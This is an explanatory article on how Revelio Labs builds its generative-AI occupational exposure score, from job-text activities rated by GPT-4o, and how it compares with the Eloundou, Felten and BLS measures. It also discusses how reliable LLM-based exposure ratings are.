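# How Revelio Labs and Ben Zweig score occupations' exposure to generative AI

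## What is an AI exposure score, and why did Revelio Labs build its own?

An AI exposure score is a numerical estimate of how much of an occupation's work artificial intelligence could do or help with. Economists use these scores to rank occupations and check whether pay, hiring or employment changes differently in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Several groups built one in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers could compute a score immediately, while any effect on employment might take years to appear in the statistics.

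Revelio Labs, a New York company that sells workforce data, released its own score in November 2024. The score is the share of an occupation's activities that AI can perform or augment. Lisa Simon, the company's chief economist, announced it in Revelio Labs' *AI Isn’t Coming for Your Job—Unless You Ignore It* (2024). She gave auditors a score of 60% and ranked restaurant managers and foremen among the least exposed.

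### Ben Zweig and Revelio Labs

Ben Zweig is the founder and chief executive of Revelio Labs. He is a labor economist with a doctorate from the CUNY Graduate Center and teaches a course on the future of work at NYU's Stern School of Business, according to the biography on the page for his Revelio Labs podcast, *The Economics of Work*. Before Revelio, he worked as a quantitative strategist at a hedge fund and then ran workforce analytics at IBM.

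He traces the company to the contrast between those two jobs. In ai:sight's interview *Defining jobs in an AI era*, he said that everyone in finance had a Bloomberg Terminal, where everything was neatly categorized. IBM's data on its own staff was "a mess", and people doing the same work at other large companies had the same trouble. He wanted Revelio to be the Bloomberg Terminal for labor markets. Gust's startup directory page, *Revelio Labs*, dates the founding to February 2018.

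Revelio Labs' data is mostly text that other people have put online. *Measuring AI exposure using work activities from online profiles and job postings* (Simon, 2024) lists the sources: professional profiles from LinkedIn and smaller networks such as Xing, job postings from company websites and job boards, employee reviews from sites like Glassdoor, and government records such as the notices US employers file before mass layoffs. At the time, the company held about 1.4 billion job entries from 800 million people.

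Very little of this is comparable as it stands. Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) gives the example of a shop worker at Apple who may write "Apple Genius" where one at H&M writes "Retail Sales Associate". Much of what Revelio adds is therefore software that sorts employers, job titles, seniority levels, skills and activities into common categories. Investors, companies, researchers and governments use the result, according to Revelio Labs' *Ben Zweig on CNBC* (2026). Revelio has a commercial interest in the exposure score because it sells activity data, and a score that depends on that data helps to sell it.

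### Jobs as bundles of activities

The score is based on the idea that a job is a bundle of activities. In the ai:sight interview, Zweig defined a job as the work activities an employer hires someone to do, and an occupation as a group of similar jobs. He described skills as belonging to the person, who uses them to carry out the activities.

Zweig stresses the difference between skills and activities. He argues that AI automates tasks and has no skills in this sense, so a company that has catalogued its staff only by skill can't look up what a new tool might take over. He also thinks AI can automate some part of every job, perhaps 10% of the tasks in one and 50% in another, but never all of it, so "how many jobs can AI automate?" is the wrong question. On this view, it makes more sense to estimate a percentage for each occupation than to list the occupations AI will eliminate.

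Bank tellers show why the level of detail matters. Zweig used this example in *AI, Layoffs, and the Future of Your Career*, an interview on the Afford Anything podcast. Cash machines took over handing out money, but they also made branches cheaper to run, and tellers spent the freed time on customer relationships. Teller employment went up. Someone comparing occupational statistics from before and after would see more people with the same title, but would need a list of their activities to see how the work had changed.

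A weakness of viewing a job as a bundle of tasks, and of scoring it with a simple percentage, is that both treat each task as if it could be removed without affecting the others. Zweig told ai:sight that companies need to find out which tasks complement each other and which can stand alone. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, went further on Zweig's podcast. According to Revelio Labs' episode summary, he holds that the jobs safest from AI are those whose tasks are so closely connected that removing one disrupts the rest. If he is right, AI could affect two occupations with the same 50% score quite differently.

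### Exposure and adoption

Exposure is how much of a job's work AI could do or assist, whether or not anybody uses AI for it. Adoption is actual use by workers or firms. The two often go together, but not always. In its November 2024 announcement, Revelio Labs found data scientists far ahead on adoption, with as many as 30% using AI tools, while legal and customer-support roles had high exposure but lagging adoption. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also distinguishes theoretical exposure from observed use in its comparison of academic measures.

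Revelio cannot directly observe people using AI, so it infers adoption from text. In 2024 it searched job descriptions for AI-related terms. The keyword list in Simon's slides includes ChatGPT and Claude, but also Tableau and Power BI, data-visualization programs that analysts used well before generative AI. If the list is applied literally, a worker who builds sales dashboards with these programs counts as an adopter. By 2026 the company had switched to measuring adoption by firms. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) counts a company as an adopter once it advertises for "AI integrator" roles. Revelio's 2024 and 2026 adoption figures therefore measure different things, and both miss employees who use a chatbot every day but never mention it.

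The wording of the exposure definition has also changed slightly. The 2024 announcement covers activities that AI can perform or augment, while the tracker's definition covers what AI "can credibly do" and doesn't mention augmenting. If a score counts both performing and augmenting as exposure, readers can't tell from it whether an accountant will get help with reconciliations or lose that part of the job to software.

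### Why not just use O*NET?

Researchers had been measuring exposure for years before Revelio tried, usually with the Occupational Information Network, or O*NET. This US Department of Labor database describes the tasks, abilities and work activities that make up each occupation, and contains 900 occupation profiles. According to the department, the core data come from standardized questionnaires that workers complete at a random sample of businesses. This is a real strength compared with LinkedIn data, because LinkedIn users choose what to write about themselves and are not a random sample of workers.

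O*NET's main drawback is that it updates slowly. The schedule in O*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* shows new information from workers and occupational experts for 101 occupations in August 2024 and 78 in August 2025. At roughly 90 a year, updating every occupation takes about a decade, and ChatGPT is only four years old. O*NET does refresh parts of every profile annually, and it now also draws on job postings and machine learning, so the whole database is not ten years out of date.

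Simon acknowledged the earlier O*NET work in her slides and claimed two advantages over it: variation over time, and detail by company and industry.

The argument about time is that a score based on a fixed list of tasks can rise as AI improves, but it can't reflect that employers have stopped asking for some of those tasks. Dated job postings can show when this happens. In Revelio Labs' *The Tasks You Won't See in Job Postings Anymore* (2025), the company's researcher Munyikwa tracked duties disappearing from advertisements for data and document clerks while employers kept hiring people under that name.

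O*NET describes each occupation nationally, not what its members do at a particular employer. In *Tracking the Evolution of Work*, Zweig (2024) argued that the same title often covers very different responsibilities, and showed how the activities of software engineers vary. He also showed that Alphabet and Apple use different titles for the same job. His solution was to group activities differently for each client or comparison, which he illustrated with a custom scheme for Meta. Simon made a similar comparison of exposure between the chipmaker Nvidia and the rest of its industry.

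Zweig also told ai:sight that virtually no companies use the government's taxonomy, because it is poorly suited to business purposes.

Simon's argument from company detail seems stronger than her argument from time. O*NET cannot supply company detail, so even an imperfect version is new information. The argument from time needs more care, because profiles are not a fixed record of the past. *Time Travel on Professional Profiles* (Bloom, Moore and colleagues, 2026), which Simon co-wrote, used monthly versions of Revelio's data to see how people edit their work histories. It found that 19.2% of the US LinkedIn users in its sample had rewritten the title or description of a job they had already left, and the median edit came more than four years after leaving. Technology workers did this most.

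Later edits to profiles can greatly distort measurement. Bloom and colleagues counted AI-related words in descriptions of 2022 jobs, using the profiles as they stood in 2026 and as they had stood in 2022. The 2026 versions overstated the presence of AI by around 30%. This finding applies most directly to measures of AI adoption, since it concerns AI vocabulary rather than activities in general, but activity lists drawn from old profile entries could be distorted in the same way. Revelio can correct much of the distortion by using its saved versions of profiles, which go back to August 2020. Job postings mostly avoid the problem because employers have little reason to polish old advertisements. However, postings describe the work an employer wants done, which may differ from what the new hire ends up doing.

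Coverage is another concern. For its public labor statistics, Revelio Labs uses about 104 million US profiles, or 65% of the workforce, and acknowledges that they overrepresent white-collar workers, large firms and cities. It corrects the headcounts with weights. If a nurse in Vermont has a 25% chance of appearing in the data, each one who appears counts as four. Weighting works for counting nurses but does less for describing their work, because the text for all four still comes from one person.

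Revelio still uses O*NET in part. The same methodology assigns every position to the O*NET occupation it most resembles. Revelio differs from the government database much more in the work activities it uses than in the occupational categories it uses to report them.

### From ChatGPT to the tracker

Revelio had no exposure score when ChatGPT appeared, nor for about two years afterward. In March 2023, its researchers Yan and Arslan published *Has AI Infiltrated Your HR Department?*, which discussed ChatGPT and counted public resumes that mentioned terms such as "chatbot" and "neural networks". Engineers and scientists had the highest share of these resumes, while administrative and sales jobs had the fastest growth. The count was closer to a measure of AI adoption than of exposure.

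Academic researchers published exposure scores for generative AI that spring. In *Occupational Heterogeneity in Exposure to Generative AI*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) ranked occupations' exposure based on the abilities each one requires, while Eloundou and colleagues based their scores on tasks. Both teams took their descriptions of work from O*NET.

Revelio then used other researchers' scores. On May 26, 2023, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Threatened Jobs Are Mostly Held by Women, Study Shows* (2023) reported that the company had identified the jobs at risk from a National Bureau of Economic Research study. Revelio Labs' own newsletter, *AI-Exposed Jobs Employ More Women*, credits the scores to Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, who compared what generative AI can do with the tasks that jobs require. Revelio took the 15 most exposed occupations, which employed more than 10 million people in the US,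 and added its own figures on who held them. Women held 71% of those jobs, according to Fortune (2023). Eisfeldt and colleagues had themselves used Revelio's profile data to calculate company scores from their occupation scores.

Zweig presented the activity taxonomy, which groups similarly worded activities into a hierarchy, in October 2024. In his slides, he listed measuring AI exposure as one of several uses for it, along with comparing jobs and tracking how they change. Simon presented the exposure method at NABE TEC 2024, a business economists' conference, and on November 26 she announced the score, which she called "new". There is no record of an earlier Revelio score. Revelio Labs' year-end review, *2024 Workforce Insights Wrapped*, also describes the taxonomy as new.

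In 2023, using the borrowed score, Revelio Labs expected the largest impact on HR and administrative jobs, though programmers were also on the list. In 2024, using its own score, it put database administrators, IT specialists and auditors at the top. Simon explained the change by saying that two years of experience had shown AI tools to be most useful to people who code or work with data. That may well be true, but because the company had also replaced the score, it is impossible to tell from the two rankings how much of the shift came from better knowledge of AI and how much from a different way of measuring.

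The dates also show who did what. Zweig set out the framework of jobs as bundles of activities. Simon presented the exposure method and signed the article that introduced it. Colleagues then continued the work. Abdelwahed wrote the follow-up, Revelio Labs' *How AI Is Altering Jobs, Not Eliminating Them* (2025), and Munyikwa wrote the study of job postings a few weeks later. "Zweig's score" is reasonable shorthand for the company's work, but Simon contributed at least as much to the published measure.

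In July 2026 Revelio launched the AI Labor Market Tracker, a monthly publication, and Zweig introduced it on CNBC. The tracker covers worker supply, employer demand, employment and wages, the content of work, and the hiring process. For several of these, it sorts occupations into five equal groups by exposure score and compares how the most and least exposed groups have changed since October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. An occupation's score depends on which of its activities a language model classified as ones AI can do.

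## How does Revelio Labs turn job descriptions into a score?

Revelio Labs collects job descriptions, extracts the activities they mention and groups similar activities. It then assigns each job title to an occupation, has a language model mark each activity as one AI can or cannot do, and calculates the share of "can do" activities in each occupation.

The company has documented some of these steps better than others. Simon's conference slides give the exact prompt for the 2024 ratings, but not the resulting ratings. The best source on how Revelio Labs processes text and job titles is its general *Methodologies* page, which never mentions AI exposure. The exposure score probably uses the same methods, but this is an inference.

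### Collecting the descriptions

Revelio takes descriptions of work from what people write about their jobs on resumes and online profiles, and from the "responsibilities" section of job postings. Other parts of a posting, such as degree requirements and health insurance benefits, don't describe the work itself.

Revelio Labs cleans both the profiles and the job postings. For its public labor statistics, it removes profiles that look fake, for example because the name contains numbers or the person has oddly few connections for someone so senior. It also merges multiple profiles of the same person. Postings can be duplicated too, since an employer may advertise one opening on its own website and several job boards. With more than 5 billion postings, the company can't compare every pair, so it first looks for matching titles, employers and locations, and then compares the text of those that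 were online at the same time.

It isn't clear whether the 2024 score used both profiles and job postings. The title of Lisa Simon's slides mentions both, but her Revelio Labs article announcing the score refers only to position descriptions in profiles. By August 2026 the company was following activities in both, according to Revelio Labs' *Lisa Simon on How AI Is Changing Work* (2026). The choice of text could affect the score because profiles and postings are biased in different ways.

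### Building the activity taxonomy

Revelio Labs next turns loose sentences into standard activities. A profile might include "responsible for month-end close and liaising with external auditors", which contains at least two activities. One of the standardized activities on Simon's slides is "Analyze financial data for compliance insights". She doesn't explain how the software picks activities out of a paragraph.

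Revelio then converts each activity into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. "Reconcile accounts" and "check ledgers against bank statements" share no words, but their embeddings should be close together. The embedding for "Provide customer service", an example from Zweig's slides, should be far from both.

In his slides, Zweig says only that Revelio clusters these embeddings into a hierarchy. Revelio Labs' *Datasets* describes in more detail how the company clusters job titles, and the company probably clusters activities in much the same way. Each item starts in its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges clusters that are close together until only a few broad groups are left. With four activities, it might first join "reconcile accounts" to "check ledgers", then "answer customer calls" to "handle complaints", and finally put all four under a broad label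 like "Business Operations", which appears on Simon's slide.

Revelio can cut this tree at any height to get broader or narrower groups. Its job taxonomy ranges from 17,000 roles down to 10 categories, and its skills taxonomy from 35,000 skills down to 15. The same documents don't include a range for activities.

Revelio Labs' *One language for every role, skill, and activity in your workforce* describes two phases for making a custom taxonomy like the one Zweig showed for Meta. The first uses public data and takes one to three weeks, and the second refines the taxonomy with the client's own records over one or two months. A client that calculated exposure with its custom taxonomy could get a different score from the published one for the same job, just because the list of activities would be different.

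### Matching job titles to occupations

An occupation's score also depends on which jobs Revelio assigns to it. The software removes words like "senior" and "principal" from each title, then places the title near others that involve similar activities. Revelio Labs names each group after a title that is both common and close to the group's center.

Job titles alone are often too vague to show what someone does. An associate at an investment bank does different work from an associate at a law firm, and "manager" can describe many kinds of work. So Revelio also looks at the person's job description, skills and career history. It may classify someone whose title is just "manager" but who used to develop software as a technical manager.

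According to its August 2025 methodology, Revelio Labs makes separate embeddings of the job's title, the description, the skills, the career history, and what others with the same title at the same firm have written. It averages these embeddings, giving more weight to the ones that contain more information. It then compares the average with an embedding of each O*NET occupation to find the one the job most resembles.

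Junior and senior auditors would therefore fall into the same occupation and get the same occupation score. If the senior auditors mostly manage people and the juniors mostly check records, the score describes neither group very well.

### What did Revelio ask GPT-4o?

In 2024, Revelio relied on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had released that May, to judge AI's abilities. Simon's prompt introduced a list of 500 work activities and asked the model to classify each by whether "you can perform them instead of a human or not", with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

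The prompt also told GPT-4o to make some assumptions about its own limits:

- It could not directly take over the management of teams and people "at this time".
- It could not deal directly with healthcare patients.
- It could not do manual work in construction or food preparation.

The prompt said "you" rather than "AI", so GPT-4o was rating itself. Taken literally, the question leaves out robots, self-driving vehicles and specialized medical software. The prompt offered no rating between 0 and 1 and set no standard for how good or how fast the work had to be. It also didn't name an occupation, so "Analyze financial data" would get the same rating for a corner shop's bookkeeper as for someone at a hedge fund.

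Simon doesn't say whether the 500 activities were a complete level of the taxonomy or one batch from a longer list. If they were the complete list, then 500 yes-or-no answers determined the score of every occupation in the data. A wrong answer about a common activity, such as writing reports, would push many white-collar scores in the same direction, while a wrong answer about a rare one would hardly matter. Another model might also answer differently.

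### The formula

Once each activity has a rating, the calculation is a simple division:

**Revelio exposure score = activities rated 1 ÷ all activities of the occupation**

Suppose an invented occupation, the internal reviewer, consists of these ten activities:

| Activity | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reconcile account balances | 1 |
| Check transactions against company rules | 1 |
| Summarize financial records | 1 |
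| Search contracts for unusual terms | 1 |
| Build spreadsheets of test results | 1 |
| Draft review reports | 1 |
| Interview staff about procedures | 0 |
| Present findings to executives | 0 |
| Count stock in a warehouse | 0 |
| Supervise junior reviewers | 0 |

Six of the ten activities have a 1, so the score is 60%. Revelio Labs published the same figure for auditors, but not the list of activities behind it.

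A stricter rater might decide that a person has to search the contracts and draft the reports because mistakes would be too serious. That would change two ratings from 1 to 0 and lower the score to 40%. A more generous rater might instead decide that a chatbot can interview staff and present findings, which would raise the score to 80%. If one rating went up and another went down, the score would stay at 60% but reflect a different set of activities.

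This score covers only ten activities, so changing one rating moves it by ten percentage points. With 40 activities, it would move by 2.5 points. Scores for occupations with short lists are therefore more sensitive to each rating. Neither the slides nor the announcement gives the length of the lists.

They don't mention any weighting either, so presumably each activity counts equally, which is a big simplification. If internal reviewers spent half of their week interviewing staff and divided the other half equally among the other nine activities, AI could do only a third of their work by time, but the unweighted score would still be 60%. Revelio might instead count an activity more heavily when more people mention it, but the published definition doesn't make this clear.

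The taxonomy can have a similar effect. If the clustering merged the first three activities in the table into one called "review financial records", the occupation would have eight activities, four of them with a 1. The score would drop from 60% to 50% without any change in the work or in AI's abilities.

### How much of the ranking comes from the prompt?

Database administrators, IT specialists and auditors are at the top of the 2024 ranking, and restaurant managers and foremen are at the bottom. The Revelio Labs article also lists information security among the most exposed roles and manual manufacturing jobs among the least exposed.

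The prompt's wording suggests that its exclusions partly determine which occupations are at the bottom of this list, though Simon's slides don't show the results without them. A restaurant manager supervises staff and may help in the kitchen, and the prompt told GPT-4o to assume it could do neither. A construction foreman runs a crew and may do manual building work, which the prompt also ruled out.

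The exclusions cap the score. If they cover four of a restaurant manager's ten activities, say supervising staff, training them, settling their disputes and preparing food, the score cannot exceed 60%, even if GPT-4o rates itself able to do the other six. GPT-4o would probably also give a 0 to greeting guests and inspecting the kitchen, which leaves 40%. A chatbot can write the weekly schedule, but GPT-4o might have treated that as people management and given it a 0 too.

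The low scores could still be right, since GPT-4o can't cook or lay bricks, and telling it so is a sensible precaution in case it overstates its abilities. The manufacturing result also suggests that the exclusions don't explain all the low scores. The prompt ruled out manual tasks only in construction and food preparation, so GPT-4o must have given many factory tasks a 0 without being told to.

Excluding people management seems more questionable than excluding manual work, because much of what managers do involves text and numbers, such as drafting performance reviews, planning shifts or comparing job applicants. The word "directly" may have led GPT-4o to count some of these tasks as doable, but that is hard to know without seeing the ratings. The exclusion also applies to managers in every industry, including the technology and finance companies whose other staff score high.

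In its May 2025 follow-up, Revelio Labs wrote that roles with low exposure often involve manual or interpersonal work that is difficult to automate. For people management and patient care, the company had partly assumed this in its prompt. A simple check would be to rerun the prompt without the exclusions and see how far restaurant managers and foremen move in the ranking. If they stayed near the bottom, the ranking would be more convincing.

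By contrast, the high scores at the top of the ranking reflect the model's own answers, since the prompt included no statement that GPT-4o could administer databases or audit accounts. These occupations also rank high partly because the exclusions keep other occupations' scores low.

### Replacing a worker or helping one?

The prompt was only about whether GPT-4o could perform an activity "instead of a human", and didn't cover enhancing the work or doing part of it. The articles describe the result more broadly, as including activities that AI could only augment. Simon's slides, which show the prompt a few pages later, also define exposure as work that AI could perform or enhance, "fully or partially".

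The two definitions could give very different scores. AI could help with three of the four activities that scored zero for the internal reviewer, by preparing questions for the staff interviews, making slides for the executives and summarizing the junior reviewers' work for their supervisor. A chatbot would be little help with the fourth, counting stock in the warehouse. The reviewer's score would be 90% if the test were "perform or augment", compared with 60% for performing alone.

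If GPT-4o's ratings followed the literal wording of the question, Revelio's scores are too low as measures of what AI can perform or augment. The 60% for auditors would mean that GPT-4o rated 60% of the activities as ones it could do without a human, which is a more alarming claim than the one Revelio published. But with only 0 and 1 available, GPT-4o could easily have given a 1 to drafting reports when it could write only a first draft. The published scores may therefore mix replacement and assistance in proportions that can't be worked out from the totals.

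The ranking could change too, because teachers, lawyers and managers may do many things that AI can help with but not take over. A prompt about assistance would probably raise their scores more than those of database administrators, who already have a high share of ones.

### Can sampling weights fix the bias in profiles?

Revelio Labs weights each person by one divided by their chance of having an online profile. A nurse with a 25% chance counts as four people, and an engineer with a 90% chance counts as about 1.1.

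To estimate these chances, Revelio Labs compares the number of profiles in each occupation with government employment figures. Detailed figures are available for the United States. For other countries, the company estimates one chance for the occupation and another for the country, and multiplies them. If half of all nurses and half of all workers in a country had profiles, a nurse there would have a 25% chance of having one. This assumes the two are independent, which is wrong in a country where, for example, engineers use LinkedIn as much as in the US but nurses hardly use it.

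For the US public statistics, Revelio Labs also corrects for location and industry, and for companies whose staff are unusually likely or unlikely to have profiles. It checks the company figures against sources such as listed firms' annual reports.

Without these weights, Revelio's combined score for a whole company or country would overrepresent office workers and usually be too high. Suppose 100 engineers have an exposure score of 60% and 100 nurses have a score of 20%. The simple average is 40%, but the weights count the engineers as 111 people and the nurses as 400, which lowers the average to about 29%.

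Giving everyone in an occupation the same weight doesn't change its score. If every nurse counts as four nurses, every activity that nurses mention also counts four times, so the share that AI can do stays the same. Weights can change the score only if they differ within the occupation, for instance between nurses in cities and nurses in rural areas, and only if Revelio counts how often people mention each activity. The 2024 documents don't say whether the company uses weights at this stage.

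Weights also cannot make up for work that people leave out. People use their LinkedIn profiles partly to promote themselves, so they have more reason to mention a successful project than answering email. Many profiles have no description at all.

The resulting error could raise or lower the score. If internal reviewers didn't mention interviewing staff and counting stock, their list would shrink to eight activities, six of them with a 1, and the score would rise to 75%. If they instead left out summarizing records and building spreadsheets because these sound dull, the score would fall to 50%. Having more profiles wouldn't help if everyone left out the same things, but job postings offer a partial check.

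### Has the method changed since 2024?

Revelio Labs still uses its exposure score in the AI Labor Market Tracker, but doesn't name the model or the prompt behind the 2026 version on the tracker's main pages. The September 2026 page refers readers to a separate appendix for the methods. In the July issue, Revelio Labs described exposure as how much of an occupation's work "current AI systems could plausibly perform". The company may have rated the activities again with a newer model, or this may just be a looser description of the 2024 ratings.

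The July issue shows that Revelio now measures the exposure of individual job postings as well as occupations. The obvious method is to apply the same formula to the activities in a single posting. Two postings for auditors could then get different scores if one employer wants someone to check records and the other wants someone to run a team.

A newer model would probably give more activities a 1, since AI can do far more than it could in 2024. The tracker compares occupations by exposure quintile, so higher scores wouldn't necessarily change its comparisons. If every score rose by ten points, each occupation would stay in the same quintile. Dropping the exclusion for people management would affect the comparisons more, because it would raise managers' scores relative to everyone else's and could move some managers out of the least exposed group.

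## How does the score differ from those of Eloundou and Felten, and how reliable is it?

Economists had been using a similar method for more than a year when Revelio Labs had GPT-4o rate work activities in 2024. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) had people and GPT-4 rate the tasks listed in O*NET, and *Science* published a later version in 2024. Felten, Raj and Seamans released a score in 2021 that starts from human abilities, such as understanding speech or keeping a steady hand, instead of rating tasks.

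### Eloundou: could AI halve the time?

Eloundou and colleagues covered 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. For each task, the question was whether a language model could cut the time a person needs by at least half without making the result worse. Raters chose between these labels:

- E0, not exposed: a language model would save little time or lower the quality.
- E1, directly exposed: ChatGPT alone could halve the time.
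- E2, exposed through software: ChatGPT alone could not halve the time, but software built on a language model could.

Raters also had a separate label for tasks that depend on images, which the analysis merges with E2.

In his prompt, Simon instead asked whether GPT-4o could do an activity in place of a human. If an LLM cuts the time a lawyer needs to draft a contract from five hours to two, the task is exposed under the Eloundou rule, even though the lawyer still does the drafting. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of one half is "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because raters could apply it easily, and set it fairly high because they expected real savings to be smaller than the estimates.

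They then add up the labels in three ways, where E1 and E2 stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks with each label:

**α = E1**

**β = E1 + 0.5 × E2**

**ζ = E1 + E2**

For the internal reviewer, the invented occupation with ten activities, ChatGPT alone might halve the time needed to summarize records, search contracts and draft reports. It might need extra software to do the same for reconciling accounts, checking transactions, building spreadsheets and presenting findings, and the other three activities might not be exposed. That gives an α of 0.3, a β of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and a ζ of 0.7.

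This occupation's score moves from 30% to 70% depending only on how much weight is given to software that could be built but may not exist yet. That choice also affects the economy-wide estimates. The study counted about 15% of all US tasks as exposed to a language model alone, and between 47% and 56% once it included added software. Revelio's prompt did not distinguish a model alone from a model with added software, so each 0 or 1 from GPT-4o reflects an unstated choice between them.

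For most occupation scores, Eloundou and colleagues give the tasks that O*NET calls "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. When they also tried weighting tasks by importance, their results hardly changed, though leaving these weights out produced a few oddities, such as fairly high exposure for barbers. The small difference is mildly reassuring about Revelio's score, which probably doesn't weight tasks.

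### Felten: which abilities does AI relate to?

Felten and colleagues surveyed people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Respondents judged whether each of ten AI applications, including image recognition, translation and strategy games, was related to each of the 52 abilities in O*NET. Their answers give each application-ability pair a relatedness score between 0 and 1, and an ability's total exposure is the sum of its ten scores.

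Occupations use these abilities to different degrees. O*NET rates how important each ability is in an occupation and how high a level of it the work requires, which Felten and colleagues treat as its prevalence. The occupation's score is a weighted average:

**Felten score = Σ (A × L × I) ÷ Σ (L × I)**

A is an ability's exposure to AI, L is its prevalence in the occupation, and I is its importance there. The sums include all 52 abilities.

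The 2023 language-modeling version keeps the formula but counts only one of the ten applications. Suppose an occupation used just two abilities, written comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. Written comprehension has a relatedness of 0.8 to language modeling, a prevalence of 3 and an importance of 4, so its weight is 3 × 4 = 12. Arm-hand steadiness has a relatedness of 0.1, a prevalence of 2 and an importance of 2, so its weight is 2 × 2 = 4. The occupation's score is (0.8 × 12 + 0.1 × 4) ÷ 16, or about 0.63.

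That 0.63 isn't a share of anything, so it doesn't mean AI could do 63% of the work. Felten and colleagues publish their scores on a standardized scale where the average occupation is at zero. "Related" is also a weak condition. Language modeling is clearly related to written comprehension, but that alone doesn't show whether a chatbot could read a medical file well enough to be useful.

### The measures side by side

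| | Simon, for Revelio | Eloundou and colleagues | Felten and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | Activity | Task | Ability |
| Source text | Online profiles, perhaps also job postings | O*NET | O*NET |
| Rater | GPT-4o | People who knew language models well; GPT-4 | Online survey respondents |
| Question | Can you perform this instead of a human? | Would AI at least halve the time, at equal quality? | Is this AI application related to this ability? |
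| Scale | Share of activities, 0 to 100% | Share of tasks, 0 to 100%, in three versions | Relative index centered on zero |
| Variation over time | Yes, as the text changes | Only if someone rates the tasks again | Only through updates to O*NET or the ratings |
| Variation by firm | Yes | No | No |
| Availability | Selected scores published; data sold | Free | Free |

Revelio's prompt left out the occupation, and so did part of the Eloundou study. That study gave GPT-4 each task with its occupation, but its human raters mostly judged broader work activities without knowing the occupation. One such activity, "Execute sales or other financial transactions", applies both to casino cage workers, who cash checks for gamblers in person, and to online merchants, who email order confirmations. Eloundou and colleagues use this example to show how imprecise such ratings can be, and collected extra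 labels where the raters disagreed most.

### Do they rank the same occupations highest?

The three scores don't really agree on which occupations are most exposed, although they all rate office work as more exposed than manual work. Database administrators, IT specialists and auditors led Revelio's 2024 list, while genetic counselors and financial examiners led the 2021 Felten ranking. When Felten and colleagues counted only language modeling, telemarketers moved to the top, followed by college teachers of English and foreign languages. Their work relies heavily on speaking, listening, reading and writing, which raise an occupation's score under the Felten method regardless of what the person uses those abilities for.

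The Eloundou rankings depend on the rater. On the β measure, human raters ranked survey researchers first, at 84%, followed by writers and interpreters, while GPT-4 ranked mathematicians first, at 100%, followed by blockchain engineers and court reporters.

GPT-4 also gave accountants and auditors a ζ of 100%, along with 85 other occupations, while Revelio gave auditors 60%. The figures are compatible because they measure different things. The first means that a language model, with or without extra software, could halve the time needed for every task listed for the occupation. The second means that GPT-4o rated 60% of auditors' activities as ones it could take over.

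Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with an earlier version of Felten's, from 2018, and found mostly no significant relationship. They suggest that scoring abilities gives different results from scoring tasks. But their regressions also included seven other measures of automation and routine work, so the result shows that Felten's score adds little once those are accounted for. The two rankings could still be fairly similar.

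Revelio's July 2026 tracker refers readers to an appendix for checks of its hiring and employment results "with other AI scores". Its main pages give no correlation between Revelio's ranking and Eloundou's or Felten's. Such checks are valuable but limited, because the hiring result could hold under another score even if the two scores disagreed about how exposed auditors are. They are also still fairly unusual. EIG's *AI and Jobs* (2025), a study by a US think tank, used five exposure measures from four papers and noted that most earlier analyses had used only one.

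### Academic measures built on Revelio's data

Researchers often use Revelio's profiles and job postings without using its exposure score, and it is easy to confuse the data with the score. For example, Hampole and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), searched Revelio's resume and posting text for the employees at each firm who develop AI applications, then identified which workers' tasks those applications might affect.

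If a bank's engineers were building software to detect fraud, this method could assign higher exposure to staff who review transactions there than to staff with the same duties at a bank without such a project. The measure starts from what firms are doing with AI, whereas Revelio's starts from GPT-4o's answers about its own abilities. Evidence that the Hampole measure predicts hiring would show that Revelio's text is useful, but wouldn't validate Revelio's score. The same is true of the company scores that Eisfeldt and colleagues calculated with Revelio's profiles.

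### The government's combined categories

In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combined the Felten and Eloundou scores with three others, but not Revelio's. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* sorts 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. The Felten and Eloundou scores are theoretical, as is a third by Eisfeldt and colleagues. The other two are based on actual use, in conversations with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. BLS notes that all five sources were free to the public when it compiled them.

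Since the scores have different scales, BLS converts each into a percentile rank. It takes the median of the theoretical ranks and the median of the usage ranks, then uses a clustering algorithm to form the categories.

The five sources are not fully independent. Eisfeldt and colleagues applied the Eloundou rubric with a different model, so two of the three theoretical scores measure the same thing. If an occupation ranks at 0.85 and 0.80 on those two and at 0.40 on Felten's, the median is 0.80, and it would remain 0.80 even if Felten's rank fell to zero. The Claude measure also depends on the Eloundou ratings, because it counts only tasks rated there as ones AI could speed up.

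BLS lists many limits, including that the categories don't forecast employment or wages and don't separate automation from assistance. The categories are also relative, so "high" means only that an occupation is more exposed than most others. Revelio's quintiles are relative too, so an occupation with a score of 45% could fall in the most exposed fifth if most other scores were lower.

### Would another model give the same ratings?

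Different language models often give the same task different exposure scores. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three frontier models identical tasks and the Eloundou rubric. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between the models, as it would if one rated 15% of work as exposed and another rated 54%. Agreement between models was as low as 57%.

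The choice of model also changed the economic conclusions. When Yin and colleagues used the ratings to estimate effects on individual workers, the estimates varied 2.4-fold in size. At the county level, they ranged from significantly negative to positive but insignificant. Differences in scale could partly explain the variation in the worker estimates, since halving every exposure score doubles the estimated effect per point of exposure. The change of sign is more worrying because rescaling can't produce it. The models' ratings must have differed on which counties were more exposed, or on the relative size of the gaps between them.

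Even a single model can be inconsistent. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) found in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* that the labels of more than 20% of tasks changed when they adjusted only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

Comparing GPT-4's ratings with people's also leaves some doubt about reliability. In the Eloundou study, they agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was directly exposed, but both rated only about 15% of tasks that way, and two raters picking that many at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their ratings was just 0.22, though it rose to 0.65 when tasks exposed through software counted fully. Agreement was also much higher for whole occupations than for single tasks, because some of the errors cancel out across an occupation's many tasks.

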